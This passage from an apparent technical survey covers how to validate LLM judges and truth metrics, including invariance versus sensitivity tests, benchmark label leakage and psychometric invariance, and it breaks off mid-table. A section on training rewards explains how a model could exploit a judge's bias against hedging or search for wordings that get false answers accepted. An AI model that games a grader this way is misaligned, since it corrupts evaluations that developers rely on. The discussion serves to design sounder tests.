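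When a judge gives a truth verdict and a separate confidence rating, a tester can check each one. Adding "I'm not sure, but" to a claim must lower the confidence rating without changing the truth verdict. If the date in the claim changes from 4 July to 5 August, the verdict must reverse and the rating must stay the same. Replacing "I'm not sure" with "I am unsure" tests the rating for invariance, since the rewording should not affect it. If a test fails, the tester can see whether the judge misread the claim or the confidence.

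Words that express the speaker's confidence are hard to separate from words that are part of the claim. Removing "I'm not sure, but" leaves the claim intact, because the phrase describes only the speaker. In "the drug may cause drowsiness", however, "may" is part of the claim, because the drug affects some patients and not others. A judge that treated "may" as a hedge and removed it would grade "the drug causes drowsiness", a stronger claim that could be false when the original is true.

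## Can a metric pass invariance tests and still fail to track truth?

A metric that labels every claim true passes any invariance test, but nobody would knowingly use one. A partial version of this fault is easier to miss. Suppose a metric checks dates correctly and accepts everything else. It gives the same verdict on every rewrite of the Declaration example and reverses that verdict when 4 July becomes 5 August, but it would also accept the claim that the French parliament adopted the Declaration. Testers can find this fault only by measuring how often the verdict changes when it should, across many kinds of error.

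### Invariance and sensitivity as a pair

Chen and colleagues describe a judge with two numbers. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) is the text after an edit, then

invariance, S = share of harmless edits for which J(T(x)) = J(x)

sensitivity, R = share of verdict-changing edits for which J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)

S is 1 minus the flip rate on harmless edits. R is the flip rate on edits that change the correct verdict, so a high value is good. The table shows the paper's interpretation of the four combinations of high and low S and R.

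| | High R | Low R |
|---|---|---|
| High S | Valid | Insensitive: reliable, but measuring something else |
| Low S | Unstable: may change its verdict after any edit | Invalid |

An invariance test measures only S, so it cannot distinguish a valid judge from an insensitive one.

Chen and colleagues prove that S and R do not limit each other. They use a judge that changes its verdict with one probability after a harmless edit and with another after a verdict-changing edit, so S and R can take any values. Such a judge would need the type of edit as an input. A real metric receives only the text, so some combinations of S and R are impossible. Suppose a claim has three wordings, each a harmless rewrite of the other two. With two possible verdicts, at least two wordings must get the same one, so S cannot be 0 across all the pairs.

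High invariance still does not guarantee any level of sensitivity. The metric that checks only dates needs no information about the edit, and its S is 1. On a set of true claims, its R is the share of edits that change a date, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

High values of both S and R don't establish validity either, because R counts any change of verdict, including a change from right to wrong. A metric that always gave the opposite of the correct verdict would have S = 1 and R = 1. One of the truth probes described earlier came close to this, with 7% accuracy on "smaller than" comparisons.

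A metric could also track popular belief instead of truth. Changing 4 July to 5 August turns a widely believed claim into one few people believe, so this metric would change its verdict just as a sound one would. Its errors would appear only where belief and truth differ, as with the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Testers therefore also need to compare the metric's verdicts with known truth values and include common misconceptions in the test set.

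Comparing two judges on sensitivity (R) alone can be misleading if their invariance (S) differs. Many judges return a score, and a cut-off turns it into a verdict. The more scores lie near the cut-off, the more often the verdict changes, both after harmless edits and after edits that should change it. Suppose judge A has S = 0.60 and R = 0.70, and judge B has S = 0.90 and R = 0.45. If moving A's cut-off to reach S = 0.90 lowers its R to 0.20, B is the better judge at that level of invariance, even though A's original R was higher. Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at similar values of S.

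### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues used 246 edits that made a scientific sentence go beyond its evidence and 96 harmless edits. Human annotators decided which edits were harmless. Seven judges scored each sentence, and the researchers then set each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90. In the table, a widened claim covers more cases ("in this basin" becomes "in all basins"), and a strengthened claim is more definite ("may improve" becomes "improves").

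| Judge | S | R | R on widened claims | R on strengthened claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
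| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. All seven would have scored well on an invariance test. Most are small, inexpensive models, so the strongest current judges may do better.

The comparison between judges is inexact because S still ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. Some judges used so few distinct scores that few cut-offs were available (two for GLM 4.7 Flash), and a stricter setting may explain part of a low R. Other differences are clearer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beats DeepSeek V4 Flash on both S and R. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a sentence the same score only 41% of the time when asked again, so noise may have raised its R. But its verdict changed after only 8.3% of the harmless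 edits, so noise is unlikely to explain most of its R of 0.561.

All seven judges reacted more often to widened claims than to strengthened ones. The average gap was 0.121, with an interval from 0.052 to 0.189. Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and decided in advance that anything below 0.10 would refute their hypothesis, so the result only narrowly supports it. The individual edits differ from one another more than the two groups do.

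| Edit | Group | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Widened | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another field | Widened | 44.5% |
| Drop a condition | Strengthened | 37.9% |
| State one observation as a general fact | Widened | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Widened | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strengthened | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strengthened | 21.0% |

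Dropping a condition counts as strengthening, yet the judges reacted to it more often than to two of the widening edits. The more useful finding may be that judges tend to overlook changes in hedges and intensifiers. By contrast, in the stated-confidence results, GPT-4o rejected many correct answers after experimenters added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Those phrases mostly described the speaker, whereas in this experiment the hedge was part of the claim, and removing it left the verdict unchanged in about four cases out of five. The studies used different judges and tasks, but together they suggest that judges can react to hedges they should ignore and also miss hedges that matter.

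The criterion here was whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports, which is close to truth but not the same. "The method reduces noise" may be true even if the only available study shows that it might. A truth metric could rightly keep its verdict when the hedge is removed, but these judges should have changed theirs. The average R of 0.319 is therefore most relevant to metrics that compare a claim with evidence, and does not estimate how often a truth metric would miss a false statement.

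The average S of 0.945 also covers fewer kinds of edits than it seems to. The paper's method section still lists added hedges among the harmless edits, but an appendix confirms that the researchers had removed those edits. They had also excluded both kinds of lengthening. The score therefore covers only changes to formatting, formal register and clause order, so a judge with a strong length bias could still have scored well.

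The paper gives no results for two further claims. The abstract reports that widening and strengthening respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the body states that the researchers did not measure this. They also planned to test whether combining several verdicts raises S without raising R, but an appendix lists that experiment as not yet run.

### Tests with injected errors

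Researchers were testing metrics for sensitivity before LLM judges became common. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) proposed five conditions for a metric that scores whether a summary is faithful to its source. The scores must have meaningful upper and lower bounds, fall as errors accumulate, respond to every common type of error, behave the same way across kinds of text, and correlate with human judgments. The list covers sensitivity to errors, which an invariance test does not measure, but none of the five conditions requires the score to stay the same under a harmless rewrite.

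To check the conditions, they inserted one, two or three errors into human-written summaries and scored the results with ten metrics. The table shows the scores from four of the metrics on one-sentence BBC news summaries, with errors that did not involve names or other entities. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and FEQA generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the source.

| Metric | No added errors | One | Two | Three | Unrelated summary |
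|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.92 | 5.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 9.32 | 9.42 | 9.49 | 9.55 | 4.94 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.56 | 83.38 | 83.26 | 80.08 |
| FEQA | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 | 1.18 |

Both ROUGE scores rose with each added error. Scores from BERTScore and FEQA fell steadily, with a correlation of −1.00 between the number of errors and the average score. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the fall, however. Three errors lowered the FEQA score by 1.81 points, about 7% of the gap between the scores of a faithful summary and an unrelated one.

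The metrics did much worse on errors that a summarisation model had made. Across 250 annotated news summaries, the correlation with the level of error was −0.17 for BERTScore and +0.04 for FEQA. Part of the difference arises because the experiment with inserted errors averaged scores over hundreds of summaries, which removes most of the variation between them, while this one used individual summaries. Even so, correlations this close to zero make a metric nearly useless for grading one summary at a time.

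Gharsallah and colleagues ran their graded test on answers to 100 questions, using one faithful paraphrase and four increasingly corrupted versions of each answer. The LLM judges were given a reference answer and scored each version from 1 to 5. RAGAS, a claim-based metric, split the answer and the reference into small claims, compared them and computed an F1 score. A cheaper variant used an open model to split the text and a separate entailment model to check the claims. The table shows the correlation between the level of corruption and the score, where −1 is ideal. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's measures whether they are in the right order.

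| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims and entailment | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims and entailment | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

The claim-based metrics followed the corruption more closely than any of the six LLM judges tested. Llama 3.3 was used in both groups, and it did better when it only split the text into claims than when it acted as a judge. However, the scoring scale gives claim-based metrics an advantage. Each level corrupts another portion of the facts, so a score based on the share of correct claims falls in even steps. The judges' instructions reserved the lowest score for answers that are mostly wrong, and a judge could reasonably give that score to the two most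 corrupted versions. The judge models are also several generations old.

A metric could do well on this test without checking any facts. Each level replaces more words from the same paraphrase, so a plain count of words shared with the reference would probably fall at each level too. To rule this out, testers could replace the same phrases with accurate synonyms and check that the score holds steady. Gharsallah and colleagues say they did not test fact-preserving changes and name such tests as the next step.

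To check the quality of the corruptions, two evaluators blindly compared versions written by the model with versions written by a human expert. They rated most pairs as equally good, but their choices barely agreed beyond chance (a kappa of 0.113), so this is limited reassurance. Some corruptions also left the central answer intact. For instance, the pipeline can change several details in a long answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate without changing who breaks it, and a judge asked only about that fact should keep its verdict.

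Other studies that inserted errors into answers also found that LLM judges often missed them. Gharsallah and colleagues cite FBI, a 2024 collection of 2,400 corrupted answers, where judges on average missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Judges given a reference answer did better than judges without one.

### Labels that can be predicted from form

Comparing a metric with labelled data exposes one that always outputs "true", since it will disagree with half the labels in a balanced set. The comparison fails as a safeguard if the correct answers in the set also look different from the wrong ones, because a metric can then match many labels based on form alone.

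Chen and colleagues measured the extent of this in public datasets that researchers use to validate judges. They trained three simple predictors without giving them the question. One used the response's length, another used ten counts, such as punctuation and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters. The table shows the best result for each dataset. "Correct choices" is the share of pairs in which the predictor's choice matched the label, and guessing would give 50%. The other columns give Cohen's kappa.

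| Dataset | Correct choices in pairs | Kappa, pairs | Kappa, single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| MT-Bench | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |

The paper describes this as 55–67% across five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has no pairs. It also argues that the datasets look sound when a predictor reads one response at a time and leak only in pairs, but it compares kappa for single responses with raw percentages for pairs. On the same scale, RewardBench and RM-Bench leak more in single responses than in pairs. Leakage in single responses matters for truth metrics because they usually grade one answer at a time.

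RewardBench shows how a control for length can overcorrect. According to Chen and colleagues, its design was meant to keep the correct response from being longer than the wrong one. In the released data, choosing the shorter response is right for 59.7% of pairs, so a reward model that had learned to prefer brevity would score above chance.

These leaks don't make all agreement meaningless. The predictor that reads only form is wrong on 37.6% of RewardBench pairs. A judge with 90% agreement can be wrong on at most 10% of all pairs, so it must be right on at least 27.6 of those 37.6, or 73% of the pairs where form misleads. A judge with 65% agreement might be using almost nothing but form. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the difference,

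validation power = human agreement − agreement of the best form-only predictor

with both terms corrected for chance. If this is near zero, agreement with the labels tells us nothing about whether a judge reads the content.

Most of these labels also record preferences. The MT-Bench labels are human votes, so some of the 67.4% may reflect what the voters were asked to judge. That reason would not justify an effect of form on labels that are supposed to mark truth.

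### TruthfulQA's multiple-choice answers

TruthfulQA has true and false labels, but its multiple-choice version can be partly solved without the questions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and the options are smoking weed, smoking marijuana, drug use and the loss of childhood innocence. Only one option can be correct, so a reader can reject smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, and then pick the only option that isn't about drugs. Turner's program reached about 67% on 256 questions, where guessing would give 22%.

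In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, matched in length and format where possible. They also argued that models had probably not exploited the flaw, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version, which has no extra options to give clues. This evidence is weak because guessing gives 50% with two options and much less with five, so a model that partly exploited the old options could still score higher on the new ones.

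A model can still often pick the true answer in the replacement without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on half of the new answer pairs without their questions, and it chose the true answer in 83% of the rest. Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge rather than from the form of the answers, because many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements. A language model can recognise "water can be turned into wine" as false without seeing the question.

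*Judging by the Cover* (2026) gives a better estimate of how much form alone contributes. Its classifier uses no language model and only six features: whether the answer opens with a negation, the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the word count, the average word length and the variety of vocabulary. It separates true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation is the strongest cue, because 25% of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference arises because the questions ask about misconceptions, so the truthful reply is often "No".

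On the question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark, the same six features reach an AUC of 0.973, mostly because the false answers are longer. This casts doubt on the AUC of about 0.98 that Cho and colleagues' truth probes reached after training on HaluEval, because the probes may have learned little more than answer length.

A metric trained on labels like these can learn the cues instead of the truth. *Judging by the Cover* tested this with 131 new questions in which the false answer is longer, hedged or opens with a negation, and the true answer is a bare statement. It compared classifiers trained on the original 790 TruthfulQA pairs with those trained on a cleaned set of 476 of the pairs. In the cleaned set, the six features predict which answer is true with only 52.2% accuracy.

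| Classifier | Trained on original pairs | Trained on cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

Five of the nine classifiers tested improved significantly after six misleading cues were removed from the training data. Before that, four of the five did worse than guessing, as they would if they were relying on the cues. Two remained slightly below 50% afterwards, so removing the cues was not enough for them to distinguish true from false statements.

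Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference. On difficult mathematics problems, they used Scott's π, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, to measure how closely several graders agreed with a rule-based checker. Multiple choice scored 0.26. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference scored 0.97. A reference answer can therefore matter more than the size of the judge, at least where the right answer is a short mathematical expression.

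## How much invariance must a valid truth metric show?

Nearly every metric in the studies above changes some verdicts after harmless rewrites, so users have to decide how much change to accept. They could choose among five standards: identical verdicts on every rewrite, no more change than rerunning the metric on the same text causes, change below a fixed tolerance, effects of form that are small compared with the effect of truth, and an unchanged ranking of systems. The standard a metric has to meet depends on how people use its verdicts.

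### Identical verdicts on every rewrite

Chen and colleagues define a valid judge by the strictest standard. The judge must give the same verdict after every harmless edit and a different one after every edit that changes the correct verdict. The case for this is simple. If a rewrite leaves the correct verdict alone and the metric switches between "true" and "false", one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Each flip therefore adds at least one error to a pair of verdicts, which gives

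average error rate over originals and rewrites ≥ flip rate / 2

A metric with a flip rate of 20% is wrong at least 10% of the time, and a perfect metric never flips.

No finite test can confirm that a metric meets this standard. A metric that changes its verdict on 1% of rewrites still has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300. A metric that gives different verdicts on identical input will usually fail, even if the rewrites themselves have no effect. In practice, Chen and colleagues relaxed their own definition and required judges to keep at least 90% of their verdicts after harmless edits. Under their rule, a judge that falls below 90% is uninterpretable, however often it reacts to real changes.

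### No more change than repetition causes

A more lenient standard requires only that the excess flip rate be zero, so that a metric's noise isn't counted against it twice. But it is hard to show that the excess is zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect the effect. He cites a survey of one psychology journal in which around 38% of articles with non-significant results concluded that there was no effect. In very large tests, by contrast, even a trivial excess becomes significant. A rule of "no significant excess" therefore gives testers a reason to use few items.

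The standard also sets no limit on noise. A metric that changes 20% of its verdicts when rerun on the same text and 20% when the text is rewritten would pass, even though at least 10% of its verdicts must be wrong.

### Change below a fixed tolerance

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter. The tester chooses the smallest effect that would matter, δ, and runs two one-sided tests, one to reject effects of −δ or lower and the other to reject effects of +δ or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the tester can treat the effect as too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

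Suppose that adding a hedge lowers a metric's acceptance rate by 1 percentage point, and that δ is 5 points. With 400 claims, the standard error might be 1.2 points, so the interval would run from −3.0 to +1.0 and the metric would pass. With 50 claims and the same 1-point drop, the interval would run from −6.6 to +4.6 and the metric would not pass. Neither drop differs significantly from zero, but only the larger test is evidence that the hedge lowers the acceptance rate by less than δ.

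Testing a tight tolerance takes many items. Based on the sample sizes that Lakens gives, a tester who compares each claim with its own rewrite needs about 215 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 standard deviations, if the true effect is zero. Ruling out effects of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 860 pairs.

Lukassen and colleagues took their tolerance of 5 in 100 from this tradition and describe it as a judgment call. They used it to prove that judges are biased. Someone who wants to certify a metric has to prove instead that any bias is within the tolerance, so an unclear result counts as a failure.

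The hard part is justifying δ. In drug development, regulators often set it, for example by treating differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better justification use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This would be a poor rule for certifying truth metrics, because a smaller test would permit a larger bias. Lakens prefers bounds based on theory or cost-benefit analysis, and for a truth metric the harm from a given bias can often be calculated.

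### Form compared with truth

One way to judge the size of an effect is to compare it with the effect of truth. The acceptance rates in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* allow this comparison for hedges. The table uses GPT-4's answers. The effect of truth is the acceptance rate for plain correct answers minus the rate for plain incorrect ones, in percentage points.

| Judge | Effect of truth | Loss when a correct answer is hedged | Ratio |
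|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 62.7 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 19.0 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.8 | 47.2 | 1.13 |

Hedging lowered Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate more than falsehood did. It accepted 53.2% of plain falsehoods but only 47.8% of hedged truths, which is hard to defend for any use. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale, so a tester can use it to compare a metric that scores from 0 to 1 with one that scores from 1 to 10. Whether GPT-4o's ratio of 0.25 is small enough still depends on how often the systems under test hedge.

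### How hedging reverses a ranking

Suppose that GPT-4o grades two systems. System A is right 80% of the time and hedges 60% of its answers. System B is right 76% of the time and hedges 10%. GPT-4o accepts 92.7% of correct answers when they are plain and 73.7% when they are hedged, and 17.9% and 11.4% of incorrect ones. If p is the share of a system's answers that are correct and h the share that it hedges, the percentage that GPT-4o accepts is

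score = p(92.7 − 19.0h) + (1 − p)(17.9 − 6.5h)

This assumes that a system hedges equally often whether it is right or wrong, and that its own hedges have the same effect as the ones the experimenters inserted.

| System | Correct | Hedged | Score with no hedges | Lost to hedging | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 77.7 | 9.9 | 67.8 |
| B | 76% | 10% | 74.7 | 1.6 | 73.1 |

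System A is 4 points more accurate than System B but scores 5.3 points lower. A's score falls below B's once A hedges more than about 28% of its answers. At its actual hedging rate of 60%, A would have to be right 88% of the time to match B's score.

The bias itself is not enough to cause the reversal. If B also hedged 60% of its answers, its score would fall to 65.1 and A would lead by 2.7 points, with exactly the same judge. Write D for the number of points a system would lose by hedging every answer, which is about 16 here. Then, approximately,

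score of A − score of B = 74.8 × (difference in accuracy) − D × (difference in hedging)

An effect of form distorts a comparison in proportion to how much the systems differ in that form.

The result also depends on the judge and on the answers used to measure its bias. The table repeats the calculation for the same two systems with other acceptance rates from the benchmark.

| Judge | Source of the acceptance rates | A | B |
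|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | GPT-4's answers | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | Bing's answers | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4's answers | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | GPT-4's answers | 59.1 | 80.4 |

Llama-3-70B gets the order right, though by only half a point. With the rates for Bing's answers, GPT-4o puts the two systems almost level.

Real systems probably hedge more when they are wrong. If A hedges all its wrong answers and enough right ones to bring its hedging rate to 60%, its score rises only to 68.8, because most of the loss comes from hedged correct answers. The order then reverses at a hedging rate of about 37% instead of 28%.

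The approximate formula can also supply a tolerance with a reason behind it. To keep two systems in the right order, D must be smaller than

74.8 × (difference in accuracy) / (difference in hedging)

For systems 50 points apart in hedging, the limit is 6 points if they differ by 4 points in accuracy, and 1.5 points if they differ by 1. A tolerance of 5 points is therefore strict enough for the first comparison but far too loose for the second. If the systems also differ in length and tone, the effects of those differences can add to the effect of hedging, so each effect needs a smaller limit.

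### An unchanged ranking

People who only want to know which system is best might skip these calculations and check that the ranking stays the same after the rewrites. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the related argument that an evaluation has failed if a model drops in the ranking because a strict judge replaced a lenient one.

A stable ranking is easy to achieve when the systems are far apart, and it does not guarantee that the next system added will be ranked correctly. GPT-4o would rank any number of systems correctly as long as they all hedged at the same rate, but it would misplace a new system that hedged more. A ranking also gives no estimate of accuracy. System A is right 80% of the time, so its score of 67.8 is far too low even when it ranks first.

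*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* proposes estimating a judge's biases together with the systems' abilities. Its statistical model uses the two systems' abilities, the order of their answers, the judge's affinity for each system and features such as length to predict which answer the judge will prefer. This can remove a known bias from a ranking, but it works poorly when an answer's form is strongly correlated with the system that wrote it. If one system hedges every answer and the other never does, it is impossible to tell from their ordinary answers whether the judge dislikes the hedges or the system. Only rewriting the same answers with and without hedges can separate the two effects.

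### Similar systems, different styles and training

A truth metric needs the least invariance when it is used to compare average scores across similar systems, such as successive versions of one model. If the versions hedge equally often and write at the same length, the losses nearly cancel, and even GPT-4o's bias has little effect on the comparison. An update that changes the style can make the comparison misleading. A developer who trains a model to admit uncertainty might see its score fall and wrongly conclude that it had become less accurate.

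Comparing systems with different styles requires a tolerance like the one above. Here it limits the net change in acceptance, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average.

When the metric supplies a training reward, the model's style responds to the metric. Suppose that GPT-4o's acceptance is the reward, with 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of

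plain answer: 0.179 + 0.748p

hedged answer: 0.114 + 0.623p

The plain answer scores higher at every value of p, including zero, so training would push the model to stop hedging even when it is almost certainly wrong.

Average invariance is not enough for this use. Imagine that a tester tries 100 wordings of false claims. Ninety-nine leave the acceptance rate at 18%, and one raises it to 60%. The average is 18.4%, which would satisfy almost any tolerance, but a model that discovers the one effective wording can use it in every answer. The tester therefore has to limit the largest shift instead of the average:

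average case: mean of [J(T(x)) − J(x)] over all rewrites T ≤ δ

worst case: maximum of [J(T(x)) − J(x)] over all rewrites T ≤ δ

Here J is the metric's acceptance rate, x is a false claim, and T(x) is a rewrite of it.

Selection can exploit a metric even without training. If each rewording of a false answer independently has a 2% chance of acceptance, submitting 50 rewordings gives a 64% chance that at least one is accepted. If the 2% comes from noise, submitting the same text 50 times works equally well, so an excess flip rate of zero does not protect against selection. Training exploits pure noise less easily, because noise does not consistently favour any wording.

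Ordinary candidate answers may not reveal the worst case. In the best-of-64 test by Fein and colleagues, removing the effect of length barely improved accuracy, but nobody had written those 64 solutions to exploit that effect. A better test has a language model search for rewrites of false answers that raise the score, and has people confirm that the rewritten answers are still false. The largest increase found is still only a lower bound on the largest possible increase.

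### Measurement invariance in psychometrics

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare test scores across groups of people. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a definition by Meredith from 1993, which in simplified notation is

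F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the trait and g is the group. For a truth metric, X is the verdict, ξ is whether the answer is correct, and g is its form. GPT-4o fails the condition because it accepts plain and hedged correct answers at different rates.

The condition is weaker than requiring identical verdicts because it concerns the distribution of verdicts. If a rewrite changes as many verdicts on correct answers from true to false as from false to true, the metric still meets the condition for those answers.

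Psychologists distinguish several levels of invariance, which correspond fairly well to the uses above. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes "metric" invariance, in which a given increase in the trait raises the score equally in every group, and "scalar" invariance, in which the groups also have equal starting points. In the hedging example, the starting point is the acceptance rate for incorrect answers, and the increase is the gap between the rates for correct and incorrect answers. For GPT-4o, the starting point is 17.9% and the increase is 74.8 points for plain answers, compared with 11.4% and 62.3 points for hedged ones. If the increases were equal but the starting points were not, a given difference in accuracy would produce the same difference in score between two systems that always hedge as between two that never do. Comparing a system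 that always hedges with one that never does would also require equal starting points.

The psychometric levels of invariance don't transfer exactly to truth metrics. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance does not always justify comparing group means when the items are yes/no questions or ordered categories, as most truth verdicts are. Psychologists need statistical models to test invariance because they cannot observe the trait directly. But a tester who has answers already labelled correct or incorrect can compare the metric's acceptance rates without such a model.

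Comparing individual verdicts requires more than comparing averages. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that scalar invariance is not enough for comparing individuals from different groups by their total scores. The groups must also have equal average levels of the trait and equal reliability. Truth metrics have the same problem. Suppose a perfectly invariant judge accepts 92.7% of correct answers and 17.9% of incorrect ones, however they are phrased. If 80% of plain answers are correct, an accepted plain answer is correct 95% of the time. If only 40% of hedged answers are correct, an accepted hedged answer is correct 78% of the time. Someone who uses the judge to filter answers one by one should therefore trust an accepted plain answer more than an accepted hedged one, even though the judge has no bias.

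Psychologists disagree about how much invariance matters. *To Check or Not to Check?* argues that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. It considers invariance unnecessary because an item about self-image may reasonably work differently for men and women. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies to similar criticism with two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions.

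The argument that invariance is unnecessary is weak for truth metrics. What counts as a positive self-image may differ between groups, but the date of the Declaration doesn't change with the wording of the claim. The exception is a hedge that becomes part of the claim, and stating the criterion deals with that case. The argument that invariance is insufficient applies in full, since a metric that accepts every claim is invariant but not valid. *To Check or Not to Check?* also points out that the usual checks miss an influence that affects all items equally. Testers of truth metrics can detect such an influence by changing the tone of a claim and nothing else, whereas psychologists cannot change only a person's sex or nationality.

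### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, examine when a model that passes such tests also makes better predictions. Let Z be a feature that should not matter, such as tone, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

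f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

This is the standard of identical verdicts, extended to versions of the text that nobody has written.

They work out the conditions such a predictor must meet in ordinary data, without rewrites. These depend on whether the label shaped the text or the text determined the label. When benchmark authors deliberately write a false answer, the label comes first, and the predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. This is the same condition as measurement invariance. When people read a review and vote on whether it was helpful, the text comes first. In that case, the predictions must be independent of Z overall, provided that Z and the label are linked by a common cause and not by how the data were selected.

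Requiring a metric's verdicts to be independent of hedging overall would be a mistake. Suppose that 90% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones are correct. A perfect metric accepts those shares, so its verdicts depend on hedging overall, although not among correct answers or among incorrect ones. Forcing the two acceptance rates to be equal would add errors. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the part of the text that Z does not affect is statistically independent of Z. This assumption fails for hedging, because what a speaker knows influences both the claim and the hedge.

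Their experiments also show how enforcing invariance can go wrong. They trained classifiers with a penalty for breaking the relevant condition. One dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and words such as "not" are a misleading cue that the sentences contradict each other. The right penalty greatly raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of pairs and slightly lowered overall accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, and accuracy on the worst group fell to zero.

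Full invariance can also discard useful evidence. In one example from Veitch and colleagues, enthusiastic reviewers write in more detail, which makes their reviews more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that detail, even if it is informative in every setting. They prove that the best invariant predictor therefore doesn't always have the best worst-case performance across settings. It does if the link between Z (here, enthusiasm) and the label is purely spurious and some further conditions hold.

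Length can have the same kind of causal link to truth. A model asked for a longer answer may show its working, and a judge that checks the working can catch mistakes. A metric invariant to every effect of the request for length would have to ignore the working. A sensible test would require only that the verdict stay the same when filler is added and the evidence in the answer is unchanged.

Hedges are more like a spurious cue, because their link with truth can vary between speakers. If half of all claims are true and a metric cannot check them, it could accept plain claims and reject hedged ones, or it could ignore the hedges and guess.

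| Speaker | True claims hedged | False claims hedged | Accuracy using hedges | Accuracy ignoring hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges mostly when wrong | 20% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Hedges regardless | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Hedges mostly when right | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Using the hedges helps with the first speaker but does serious harm with the third. A developer can also remove the benefit by deleting every hedge. The metric then accepts everything and is right half the time. Ignoring hedges is therefore safer when the metric grades unfamiliar systems or supplies a reward, but it wastes information when the metric grades a single speaker whose calibration is known and stable.

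### What a test report should contain

Because the uses differ so much, a report has to give readers the information they need to decide whether a metric is invariant enough for their own use. The last column gives example entries for a metric that ranks question-answering systems.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What "correct" means, and how hedges and refusals count | The proposition matches the reference answer; refusals have their own label |
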